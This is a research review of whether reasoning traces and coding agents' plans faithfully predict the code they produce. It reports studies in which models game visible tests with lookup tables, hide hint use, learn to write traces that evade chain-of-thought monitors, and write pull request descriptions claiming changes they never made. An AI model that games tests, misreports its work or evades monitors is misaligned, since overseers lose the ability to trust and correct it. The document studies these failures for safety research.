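In *Schrödinger's CoT* (short for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace), Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in a much simpler task than programming. They gave gpt-oss-20b pairs of three-digit numbers to add, with the steps written out in a fixed format. For example, to add 435 to 111, the trace starts with 111 + 400 = 511 and then 511 + 30 = 541. The researchers changed the 511 at the start of the second step to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641. Across five such steps in 256 traces, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only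 had to copy the final sum from the previous step, it copied an altered sum about half the time.

The team then let the model continue freely after an altered step and labelled 60 of the results by hand:

| What the model did | Traces |
|---|---|
| Openly corrected the error | 44 |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 2 |
| Added a step that made the error harmless | 6 |
| Gave the right answer despite its faulty reasoning | 8 |

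Kang and colleagues see the last two groups as signs that the model was justifying an answer it had already worked out. They are more cautious about the open corrections. The model may have checked the step and found the mistake, or may only have noticed that the step didn't fit an answer it already knew.

To find out whether the error changed the model's internal process, the researchers recorded its attention weights on 20 other additions without errors, then forced the model to use those weights while it processed a trace with an altered number. At the step they studied most closely, the model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when it computed its own weights. With weights recorded from traces with errors, the rate was 14.7%, so the increase wasn't just a side effect of replacing the weights.

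The likely explanation is that the model normally reads the number from the previous step, but attends elsewhere when it detects that the number is wrong. An experiment that plants an error and counts how often the model follows it would then underestimate how much the model relies on its reasoning in ordinary use. Another of the team's tests supports this explanation: changing the model's hidden states had the most effect in the middle layers, perhaps because the early layers had already checked for errors.

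The 73.3% may not be the true rate of reliance either, because forcing a model to use attention weights from another problem could make it depend on a number that it would otherwise have partly ignored. The effect was weaker for most of the other steps. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on code, where a plan may affect hundreds of tokens and the model is less likely to know the answer in advance.

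The objection applies to other studies that alter single steps. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) makes small random changes to the numbers in a step and checks whether the model's answer changes. It calls a step "decorative" if these changes have little effect. A step could get that label because the model never used it, or because the model used the original and rejected the altered version.

This problem affects negative results most. If a model writes a correct dynamic programming solution after a greedy plan is planted in its reasoning, it may still depend heavily on its plans when they are sound. When a program does follow a planted error, the planted text clearly affected that run. This shows that reasoning can steer the program, but not that the model's own reasoning determined the program it originally wrote.

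One way to avoid triggering error correction is to plant a different plan that also works. For `min_coins`, researchers could plant a breadth-first search, which tries every total reachable with one coin, then with two, and so on until it reaches the amount. If the model then switches from dynamic programming to this search, the planted plan influenced the program. Pass rates would not reveal the switch, because both programs are correct, and RFEval's contrast condition would exclude the problem for the same reason. Researchers would have to compare the algorithms in the code instead.

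## Whether coding agents follow their plans

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex often work over dozens of steps and write short messages in between, instead of writing one trace and then one program. The plan may be spread over many of these messages, and test results can give the agent good reasons to change it. The final patch combines the edits from all these steps but leaves out any that the agent later undid.

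Studies of agents also differ in the text they examine. Some give the agent a plan and check whether it complies, which mainly measures how well it follows instructions. Others examine the description that an agent writes after finishing, when it can look at the code. Only studies of plans that the agent wrote itself before editing directly test whether stated reasoning predicts code.

### Revising a plan and departing from it

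Suppose an agent repairing `average_valid` in a real repository plans to return 0.0 when no valid readings are left. Then a test fails because a chart elsewhere in the project depends on getting `None`, so the agent returns `None` instead. The patch no longer matches the original plan, but the change was justified. If the agent writes that the chart depends on `None`, a reader of its messages can still predict the patch.

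A fair test would compare each edit with the latest version of the plan before it. It would also separate changes the agent announced from those it didn't, which may be shortcuts or harmless improvements.

*Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) compares Claude Code and Codex on the same data-analysis procedure. Claude Code silently corrected three mismatches and carried on. It also raised the length limit for a model-written manuscript from 4,096 tokens to 16,000, which produced a more complete text. Codex interrupted one run three times to correct itself. An uninterrupted run evidently doesn't show that the agent followed the procedure.

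### Compliance with a supplied plan

The largest study of plan-following is by Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*. They used SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent that can run on different language models. Its standard instructions contain a plan with four phases:

1. **Navigation:** find and read the relevant files.
2. **Reproduction:** write a new test that fails because of the bug.
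3. **Patch:** edit the code to fix the bug.
4. **Validation:** run the new test and write others to check the fix.

The researchers supplied every plan in the study. They compared the standard plan, no plan, and six variations of the standard plan. Each variation made one change: leaving out reproduction, leaving out validation, adding runs of the project's existing tests, adding a summary of the changes, moving the patch before reproduction, or repeating the standard plan every five steps.

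The 21,120 trajectories, or records of an agent's steps, come from GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. They cover 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified but only 31 from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark designed to overlap less with the models' training data.

Software assigned each action to a phase and then calculated compliance from three ratios:

```
coverage   = planned phases that occur / all planned phases
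order      = most planned phases that first occur in the right order
             / all planned phases
fidelity   = planned phases
             / (planned phases + unplanned phases that occur)

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)
```

An agent that goes straight from navigation to the patch and submits it scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity. Its compliance is 0.63, although it skipped half of the plan. An agent that completes all four phases in order but also runs the project's existing tests has a compliance of 0.93, because the plan doesn't include those tests, though Liu and colleagues consider running them useful.

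The score also doesn't depend on what the patch contains. Any edit to the application code counts as the patch phase, so an agent could get a perfect score even if its patch divides by the wrong number.

These are the compliance scores on SWE-bench Verified for six of the settings. Each cell gives the average for solved problems first and for unsolved problems second:

| Plan | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Devstral-small |
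|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reproduction | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| Without validation | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| With existing tests added | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| With a summary added | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.89 |
| Patch before reproduction | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.81 |
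| Standard, with reminders | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.91 |

Reminders raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3, so for the other models the last row is close to the result for the standard plan alone. Under that plan, Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added extra ones. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase, and the DeepSeek models often skipped phases or reordered them.

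### Does compliance help to solve problems?

Given the standard plan, Devstral-small (*p* = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (*p* = 0.032) followed it significantly more closely on problems they solved than on problems they failed. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference (*p* = 0.60). GPT-5 mini complied slightly more on problems it failed, though this may be due to chance. The model tended to skip reproduction on easy problems and follow the plan more closely on hard ones, which is a sensible adaptation.

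Even where the link between compliance and solving the problem is significant, it may not mean that following the plan helped. In the table, Devstral-small's compliance scores for solved and unsolved problems never differ by more than 0.04. The gaps for DeepSeek-R1 are much larger, but it often wrote commands in the wrong format until the run ended. A run that ends before the agent edits any code will have low compliance and no fix, however good or bad the plan was.

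Changing the plan gives better evidence of its effect. All four models solved fewer problems without a plan, with small drops for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and a large one for DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues also conclude that a poor plan is worse than none. GPT-5 mini, for example, did much worse when the plan left out the validation step. However, DeepSeek-R1's results exaggerate the harm, because it often failed on formatting even when the plan wasn't poor. It had formatting failures on 349 problems when the plan left out the reproduction step, and on 413 when the plan only added a summary at the end.

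The standard plan sometimes hindered the agents too. Each model solved between 11 and 34 problems without the plan that it had failed with the plan. Much of this was random variation, but 4 to 16 problems per model remained after the researchers accounted for it. In these cases, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test and then keep changing the patch to pass that test. The researchers warn that some of the solutions without a plan could be memorised.

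Reminders improved the success rate of all four models. Compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3, so reminders must have helped the other three in some way that the compliance score doesn't measure.

In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested LivePlan, which gives an agent advice from a stronger model when the agent skips a phase, repeats itself or gets stuck. On the Python problems in SWE-bench Pro, LivePlan raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 21.8% to 34.1%. When fixed messages replaced the advice, the rate was only 25.0%, so most of the gain came from the advice rather than from holding the agent to its plan.

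### Plan or habit?

An agent can comply with a plan because it would have worked that way anyway. Without a plan, Devstral-small still usually navigated the code, reproduced the bug, patched it and validated the fix. When the plan put the patch before reproducing the bug, the agent often kept its usual order. Its high compliance with the standard plan is therefore weak evidence that the plan guided it.

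The plan had some influence. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently when the plan left out the reproduction phase than when they had no plan. Changing the plan's text revealed this influence, as it did with the wrong plans in single-shot repair.

On SWE-bench Pro, average compliance was 13% lower. Agents spent more of their effort on searching and patching, often without reaching validation. This comparison includes only problems that at least one of the models had solved with the standard plan, so it may understate the drop on hard problems.

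### Scoring adherence with a model judge

Plans that an agent writes in its own words have no fixed list of phases. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) develops the Goal-Plan-Action framework, which uses separate model judges for different kinds of failure. Software first removes duplicated messages from the trace, then the plan-quality judge extracts the plan and assesses whether it suits the goal. If the agent replans, this judge also considers whether the new plan addresses what prompted the change.

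A separate plan-adherence judge compares the agent's actions with each planned or replanned step and gives a score from 0 to 3, which doesn't depend on the quality of the plan. If the agent states a revision, it is judged against the revised plan, so it isn't penalised for responding to evidence.

On 59 test traces, the judge's adherence scores correlated with human scores at 0.917. With the two middle scores merged, the judge and the human annotator agreed in 86.4% of cases. The judge found 89% of the adherence errors that people had labelled, but only 52% of its flags matched a labelled error. Jia and colleagues think the true precision is higher, since the human labels missed some real errors.

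These traces came from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require tools such as web search, and none involved repairing code. The researchers also had 31 coding traces from SWE-bench, but they did not score adherence in those because the agent had not written an explicit plan. How well the judge would work on coding plans is unknown.

Extracting the plan can create false mismatches. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a search for set phrases suggested that one model's actions contradicted its stated decision 26.4% of the time. When the model had to mark its decision with a tag, the rate was 0.7%. The phrase search had often picked up options the model mentioned but did not choose. These agents weren't writing code, but coding agents also discuss options they reject.

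### Plans that agents write themselves

Over a single step, agents usually do what they announce. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, labelled 120 trajectories from three repair agents by hand, comparing each stated thought with the action that came next:

| Agent | Mismatches, all runs | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
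| OpenHands | 3.2% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 3.7% | 0.0% | 4.8% |

In one mismatch, RepairAgent had found a plausible fix and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty patch. It then continued until step 38, although it had the correct patch at step 6. Mismatches were more common in failed runs, but there were only about ten successful runs per agent. The test is easy to pass. Searching for `foo` after saying "I need to inspect usages of `foo`" counts as a match, so an agent can match at every step while gradually abandoning its larger plan.

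Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' plans with their tool calls over whole sessions. The data covered 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own repositories, with 355,942 logged tool calls. Some plans came from task lists and others from ordinary messages. When a session had both, the two overlapped little (an average F1 score of 0.275, where 1 is a perfect match). Task lists tended to follow the user's request, while messages usually described the next few steps in the code. A researcher's estimate of how far an agent departed from its plan therefore depends on which text they treat as the plan.

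A language model extracted the planned steps. In a hand-checked sample of 171, 81% were really stated in the text. The researchers then reduced plans and logs to six types of action, such as reading, writing and executing, and defined divergence like this:

```
divergence = 1 - (planned steps found in the log in the planned order
                  / all planned steps)
```

This test is easy to pass. Sessions average 65 tool calls, so a plan to read a file, edit it and run the tests will match almost any log. A planned step such as "Return 0.0 for an empty list" counts as writing, so any edit to any file at the right point would satisfy it. The measure can show that an agent skipped its tests, but not that it built something different from what it planned.

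Plans may also leave out the details a reader most needs, such as how the new code will treat an empty list, even when they identify the file to be edited. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared agents' trajectories with reference plans. Claude Code's trajectories covered 79.7% of the points about where to edit, 64.5% of those about how to implement the change, and 41.6% of those about constraints and validation. Codex and OpenCode scored lower but showed the same pattern.

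Public repositories contain little material for a closer comparison. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) searched 36,710 repositories for plan files in the folders that three coding tools use. It found 85 files in 10 repositories, 66 of them in a single project. Only seven of the files had been revised in a later commit. The records don't show whether an agent or a person drafted a plan, or whether anyone used it.

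A more precise plan would be easier to check. In *Harness Handbook* (2026), a planner lists the files it will modify, add or remove, and software can compare this list with the actual changes. This comparison would catch an edit to an unlisted file, but would miss an error such as a wrong divisor within a listed file. The plan also contains the exact replacement text, so any closer match between plan and code would partly reflect copying.

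### Descriptions written after the work

Many developers read only the agent's closing report. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, a report referred to about one action in eleven. That figure alone doesn't show that the reports are misleading, because a report can reasonably leave out routine file reads. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more closely its report resembled the plan compared with the actions. This is more worrying for anyone who uses the report to check whether the agent followed its plan.

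The study doesn't establish how many of the reports' claims were false. A model judge found support in the log for 66 of 99 claims, while a human annotator found it for 36. They agreed on only 55 claims, a kappa of about 0.19 (calculated from the published counts). The researchers rightly draw no conclusion from the judge's verdicts.

Pull requests, which propose changes to a repository for others to review, provide more public data. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests written by five agents. The researchers classed 1.7% of the descriptions as highly inconsistent with the code. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor, and below 1% for Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

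These rates cover only fairly obvious mismatches. The score compares the length of the description with the size of the change, and checks whether the file types named in the description were changed and whether the description's wording suits the type of task. It can't detect whether a promised check for `None` is in the code. In a hand-labelled sample, it found only 55% of the clear mismatches, and 74% of its flags were correct.

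To find out what goes wrong, two annotators classified 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly inconsistent. The most common types were:

| Type of mismatch | Share of the 432 |
|---|---|
| Claims changes that the agent did not make | 45.4% |
| Leaves out significant changes | 22.0% |
| Contains placeholder or generic text | 18.8% |

Some of the claimed changes may have been plans that the agent never carried out. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the pull request contains changes, and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

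Developers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent. Unfinished work, rather than reviewers losing trust over a misleading description, could still partly explain it. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent requests, and developers accepted only 3.4% of those 234.

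Coding agents and human developers differ only slightly in how well they describe their code changes. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions matched their code slightly better than people's did. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents wrote better commit messages (a similarity of 0.72, against 0.68 for people) but slightly worse pull request summaries (0.86 against 0.88). Similarity scores can be high even if the description gets an important detail wrong.

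### Tools that link code to prompts

Several tools now record which conversation produced a line of code. Git AI and Cursor Blame link the line to a whole session with an agent, and PromptTrace links it to a single prompt. Tracybot (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) links it to the prompt that triggered the edit, the planning prompts before it, and the agent's replies. The extra context is useful when the final prompt is just "Go with the first option".

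These links record where code came from, not why the model wrote it. Tracybot counts up to five earlier prompts in a Claude Code or Codex session as planning if they changed no files, but it doesn't test whether the model used them.

Albu and colleagues asked 24 people to judge the tool from screenshots, and 21 rated its grouping of prompts as a fairly clear way to represent a developer's intent. The participants did not use it to review code, so the study did not test its effect on their understanding. Its main value for research may be that it stores the conversation and the resulting edits together, a record that plan files in public repositories rarely provide.

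## Whether reasoning reveals shortcuts in the code

A trace would be most useful when a program passes its tests but doesn't do what was requested. Suppose the request for `average_valid` includes two tests, with inputs `[10, 20]` and `[10, None, 20]`, and the correct output for both is 15.0. A function whose only line is `return 15.0` passes both. This is a test-specific shortcut, and a developer who looks only at the test results will miss it. The trace might reveal the shortcut if it includes a remark that the function only has to return 15.0. But it might instead contain the usual plan to drop the `None` values and divide by the count of valid readings, which would make the program look sound.

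Models can learn such shortcuts during reinforcement learning that rewards programs for passing tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model earns the reward without doing what the developers wanted. The reward usually depends only on the program, so the training doesn't directly encourage the model to mention the shortcut in its trace.

### Hints that models use without mentioning

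The best-known early evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints about the answer into the questions and found that models that used a hint often did not mention it in their reasoning. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make a model rely on hints more without making it disclose them proportionally more.

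Later results vary widely. Zaman (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that letting models generate more tokens made them mention hints more often, as much as 90% of the time in some settings. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. Results also depend on the detector, as Young's comparison of three detectors showed.

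Zaman also found that a hint can change the reasoning, and through it the answer, without being mentioned in the trace. Calling such a trace unfaithful only because it omits the hint may be too harsh, since the reasoning does influence the answer. But someone looking for shortcuts needs to know about the hint and can't learn about it from the trace.

### Lookup tables in repaired programs

Jia and colleagues tested the same question on code with Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google. Each prompt contained a faulty program from a programming contest and a set of visible tests. The model wrote a reasoning trace and then a repaired program, and its reward depended on the visible tests. Hidden tests showed whether the repair also worked on other inputs. The published example prompt includes a warning not to store the test inputs in a lookup table.

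The model soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but its pass rate on the hidden ones levelled off at about 32%. Over the same period, more and more of its programs used a lookup table that paired the tested inputs with their expected outputs.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the traces almost never mentioned the shortcut. In the published example, the task is to find one grid of symbols inside another. The trace lists inputs that the faulty program doesn't handle and includes a plan to compare parts of the grid with a sliding window. The program contains no sliding window and returns stored answers. An alignment score would have flagged this program, because the main step of the plan is missing from the code.

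### Routing information through the trace

Jia and colleagues describe the problem as one of information flow. In a faithful answer, information from the request reaches the program through the trace. In a shortcut, it goes from the request straight to the program. With X for the request, C for the trace and Y for the program, as before, they set three requirements:

```
sufficiency:   H(Y|C) is low        the trace leaves little doubt about the program
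completeness:  I(X;Y|C) is near 0   given the trace, the request adds almost nothing
necessity:     changing C changes Y
```

Sufficiency is a form of prediction, and necessity is causal influence. A hidden shortcut violates the completeness requirement. If the program returns a stored 15.0 and the trace doesn't mention that number, a reader needs the tests in the request to predict the program. But completeness is a very strict requirement for code. The name `average_valid` also comes from the request, so a trace that never repeats it is incomplete too, even though the omission is harmless.

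The researchers then tried four changes to make training favour programs reached through the reasoning trace. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and an update to its parameters makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The changes affect only this update, so the model is still rewarded for passing the visible tests.

| Training | Change to the update | Lookup tables that also appear in the trace |
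|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | None | Almost none |
| Gradient mask | Does not reinforce direct attention from the code to the request | Almost none |
| Update mask | Blocks direct attention from the code to the request | Many more |
| FACT | Disturbs the model's hidden states for the request, which makes them a less reliable source | Many more |
| CoT gradient | Lets only the trace's tokens contribute directly to the parameter changes | Many more, and most consistently |

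A lookup table needs the expected outputs, which are in the request. The update mask stops the code from attending to the request during the update, so a trace that repeats those outputs makes the table easier to predict, and training favours such traces. The gradient mask has a similar aim but leaves the model's existing attention to the request in place, which may be why it failed.

Even the update mask doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will reveal a shortcut. While writing the code, the model can still attend to the hidden states from its reasoning trace, and these can carry information that the words omit, as in the models whose hidden states encoded a cipher while their prose described palindromes.

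None of the changes eliminated the shortcut. Hidden-test results stayed about the same, and the models kept writing lookup tables. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model showed the same pattern, as did a Qwen model that the researchers trained on mathematics without hints and then tested with wrong hints. The Qwen model disclosed the hints far more reliably after training with the CoT gradient than after ordinary training, but it followed them about as often. The CoT gradient also made a model noticeably less dependent on wrong hints, but only on simple arithmetic.

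### Disclosure in prose and in draft code

Jia and colleagues define disclosure generously, counting a lookup table as disclosed if the trace also contains lookup code. In all three traces that meet this definition in their published example, the model describes what was wrong with the old program, then introduces the table as a corrected version. A reader who skipped the draft code would think the model had fixed the bug.

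These traces therefore show the program but not the reason for it. Someone who can recognise a lookup table in the draft can also recognise it in the final code. A judge model that looked for explicit signs of the shortcut gave similar results, but the text it judged included the drafts. The traces are still useful to a monitor (a model that checks traces automatically) if it isn't given the program.

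In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) got models to disclose a bad objective in prose. They trained three open models on programming problems with ten tests each and rewarded only programs that passed at least one test and failed at least one. This distorts the objective more than an incomplete set of tests does, because a correct program earns nothing. After training, 59% to 67% of the models' programs met the condition, compared with 11% to 15% for models rewarded for passing every test.

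The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, saw the request and the trace but not the program. Across this task and two others, it flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the faulty reward. The traces were mostly about what the prompt had asked for, even when the outputs did something else. For code, some traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code". The monitor did better when a trace contained a draft of the solution, because it could look for errors in the draft.

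To improve disclosure, Yan and Hewitt first had a language model compare high-scoring and low-scoring outputs and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then restarted training with this description in the prompt for half of the attempts. They removed the description from the prompt when updating the models, so the models learned to mention the objective without seeing it. Some traces then contained statements like "We need to produce buggy solution".

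The monitor now flagged 85% of the exploiting outputs, but the average rate of exploitation fell only from 87% to 79%. On the programming task, the rate fell from 62% to 60% (averaged here over the three models). The monitor also raised more false alarms about models with a sound reward, mainly on a task that involved scoring other models' responses.

### Reading the reasoning or checking the code

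Researchers disagree about how far developers should rely on traces to catch such behaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) present readable reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) quotes a definition of monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict some property of a model's actions.

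The case for monitoring is strongest when the bad behaviour requires a lot of reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states that whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the trace must contain the incriminating part in a form that a monitor can read. A shortcut that takes many steps to find is more likely to meet this condition than one that takes none. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often reveal their intent when hacking takes exploration and several steps of reasoning, but often don't when the hack is simple. Copying expected outputs into a table takes almost no reasoning, so the code-repair experiment is a hard case for monitoring.

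Monitors that see the reasoning can also catch more than monitors that see only the result. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found much lower monitorability when the monitor saw only final answers. In several examples, the reasoning included the link to a cue in the prompt, but the answer left it out. The models were small and had an unusual design, and the tasks did not involve code. A program gives a monitor much more to examine than a short answer, so seeing the reasoning could help less for code, at least when the shortcut is as obvious as a lookup table.

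The fragility is clearest when developers train a model against its monitor. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model basic Python problems with two visible tests and one hidden test. Some earlier fine-tuning had taught the model to write code for the visible tests alone. When the reward also penalised traces that a monitor rated as suspicious, the model took fewer shortcuts for about 400 training steps. It then learned to write traces that evaded the monitor and went back to the shortcuts. Fragility may also be a concern for current commercial models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor and can sometimes evade monitors, though mostly in tests that instruct it to.

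Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that stated reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They examined 1,000 recent papers on the subject and found that about 21.7% base a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning is faithful. For code, this suggests checking the program itself and giving the stated reasoning little weight. Evidence on ordinary mistakes suggests the same. In *Décalage*, the software found no check in half or more of the functions whose reasoning mentioned one.

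The experiments support checking the code. In those that involved code, the researchers identified the shortcuts without needing the trace, by running tests on the programs or searching them for lookup tables. But they knew what kind of shortcut to expect and had tests that could reveal it. A developer often has neither that knowledge nor those tests, so a suspicious remark in a trace could prompt a check that nobody had thought of.

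The two sides disagree most about what to conclude from a trace that looks clean. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, before the extra training, the monitor did not flag the traces of 82% of the exploiting outputs. Even if the monitor had never raised a false alarm, a clean trace would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.82 for exploitation, which is very weak evidence against it. An explicit statement that the model intends to write faulty code is much stronger evidence. It therefore makes sense to investigate when a trace looks bad and to keep running other checks even when it looks clean.

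### A full match that omits the real reason

An alignment score compares the text with the code instead of relying on either alone. It would have flagged the trace about the sliding window, but a high score doesn't rule out a shortcut.

Suppose a visible test expects `average_valid([10, 20, 900])` to return 15.0. The request gives no reason to ignore the 900, and the ordinary average is 310.0. The model adds a step to its plan, "readings above 500 are sensor faults, so drop them", and writes:

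```python
def average_valid(readings):
    kept = [r for r in readings if r is not None and r <= 500]
    if not kept:
        return 0.0
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
```

The program contains every step of the plan and nothing else, and a comparison of behaviour would also find no mismatch. But the model may have chosen 500 only because it lies between 20 and 900 and makes the test pass. A developer who accepts the explanation about faulty sensors will lose every genuine reading above 500.

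Anwar and colleagues prove a related point about information. Let S stand for whether the program takes a shortcut, and suppose that one can determine this from the request and the program. Then:

```
I(Y;C|X) = I(S;C|X) + I(Y;C|X,S)
```

The left side is the total the trace adds to a reader's knowledge of the program. The first term on the right is what it adds about the shortcut, and the second is what it adds about everything else. The total must be above zero for the trace to help at all, but it can be large even when the first term is zero, as when a trace gives only the names of the variables.

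It is even harder to determine why the model chose 500, because the reason is a fact about how the model worked, not a property of the program. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not apply to such questions.

### Better prose around the same code

A score can also stop being informative once developers train a model to raise it. In the original example, the plan is to divide by the count of valid readings, but the program divides by `len(readings)`. The model could raise its score by fixing the program. It could also change the plan to "divide by the length of the list", which would make the plan accurate and the match perfect but leave the bug in place. A vague plan to "average the readings" would match too, but readers would learn less from it than from the original plan.

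ReCode showed this risk with a related score, which rose in one experiment while the programs got no better. Anwar and colleagues used a reward that is closer to alignment. It measures how much more likely a program is after its own trace than after the traces from other attempts at the same problem:

```
coupling = log P(program | request, its own trace)
           - log [average of P(program | request, trace) over the group]
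```

The group contains 16 attempts, including the original. The comparison resembles the stricter shuffled baseline described earlier, so being on topic adds little to a trace's score.

This reward worked well on the Python problems. When the researchers combined it with the monitor's penalty, the model stopped taking shortcuts over the course of training, and the monitor remained accurate. A judge model's score for how completely the traces explained the answer rose from 1.7 to 2.6 out of 4. The penalty probably matters here, since coupling makes shortcuts easier to see but doesn't by itself discourage them.

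The obvious way for a model to cheat is to copy the answer into its reasoning trace. Anwar and colleagues found no sign of this in their main experiments, so they tried to provoke it in a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, using science questions. With an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of traces contained the answer at least twice. When they told the model that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, the share rose to 55.1%, and the coupling score rose from 0.051 to 0.064.

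The researchers consider the change in the score too small to matter, and a judge model classed only about 1% of the traces as deliberate gaming. The copying is still a concern for code, because a complete draft in the trace could make the coupling high regardless of the prose.

### Mismatches that are honest corrections

A low score can be just as misleading. Suppose the plan for `average_valid` is to drop the `None` values, return 0.0 if nothing is left, and divide the sum by the length of the whole list. While writing the code, the model corrects the mistake by dividing by the number of valid readings, and adds a comment that missing readings must not count towards the average.

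The program carries out 2 of the 3 planned steps. If the model had followed the plan, it would have scored 3 of 3, but the averages would have been wrong. The model told the developer about the change in the comment, but a score that compares the trace with the code's behaviour doesn't count that.

A model can also plan a shortcut and then not use it. Its trace might contain a plan to return 15.0 because that value passes both tests, followed by a program that calculates the average properly. The mismatch benefits the user, but a monitor that reads only the trace would flag the program.

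Some mismatches of this kind, however, do involve an intention to hack. Some of the models that Yan and Hewitt trained to write faulty programs wrote ones so faulty that they failed every test and earned no reward. The researchers labelled these outputs as free of hacking, so when a monitor correctly recognised the intention in the trace, it was counted as a false alarm.
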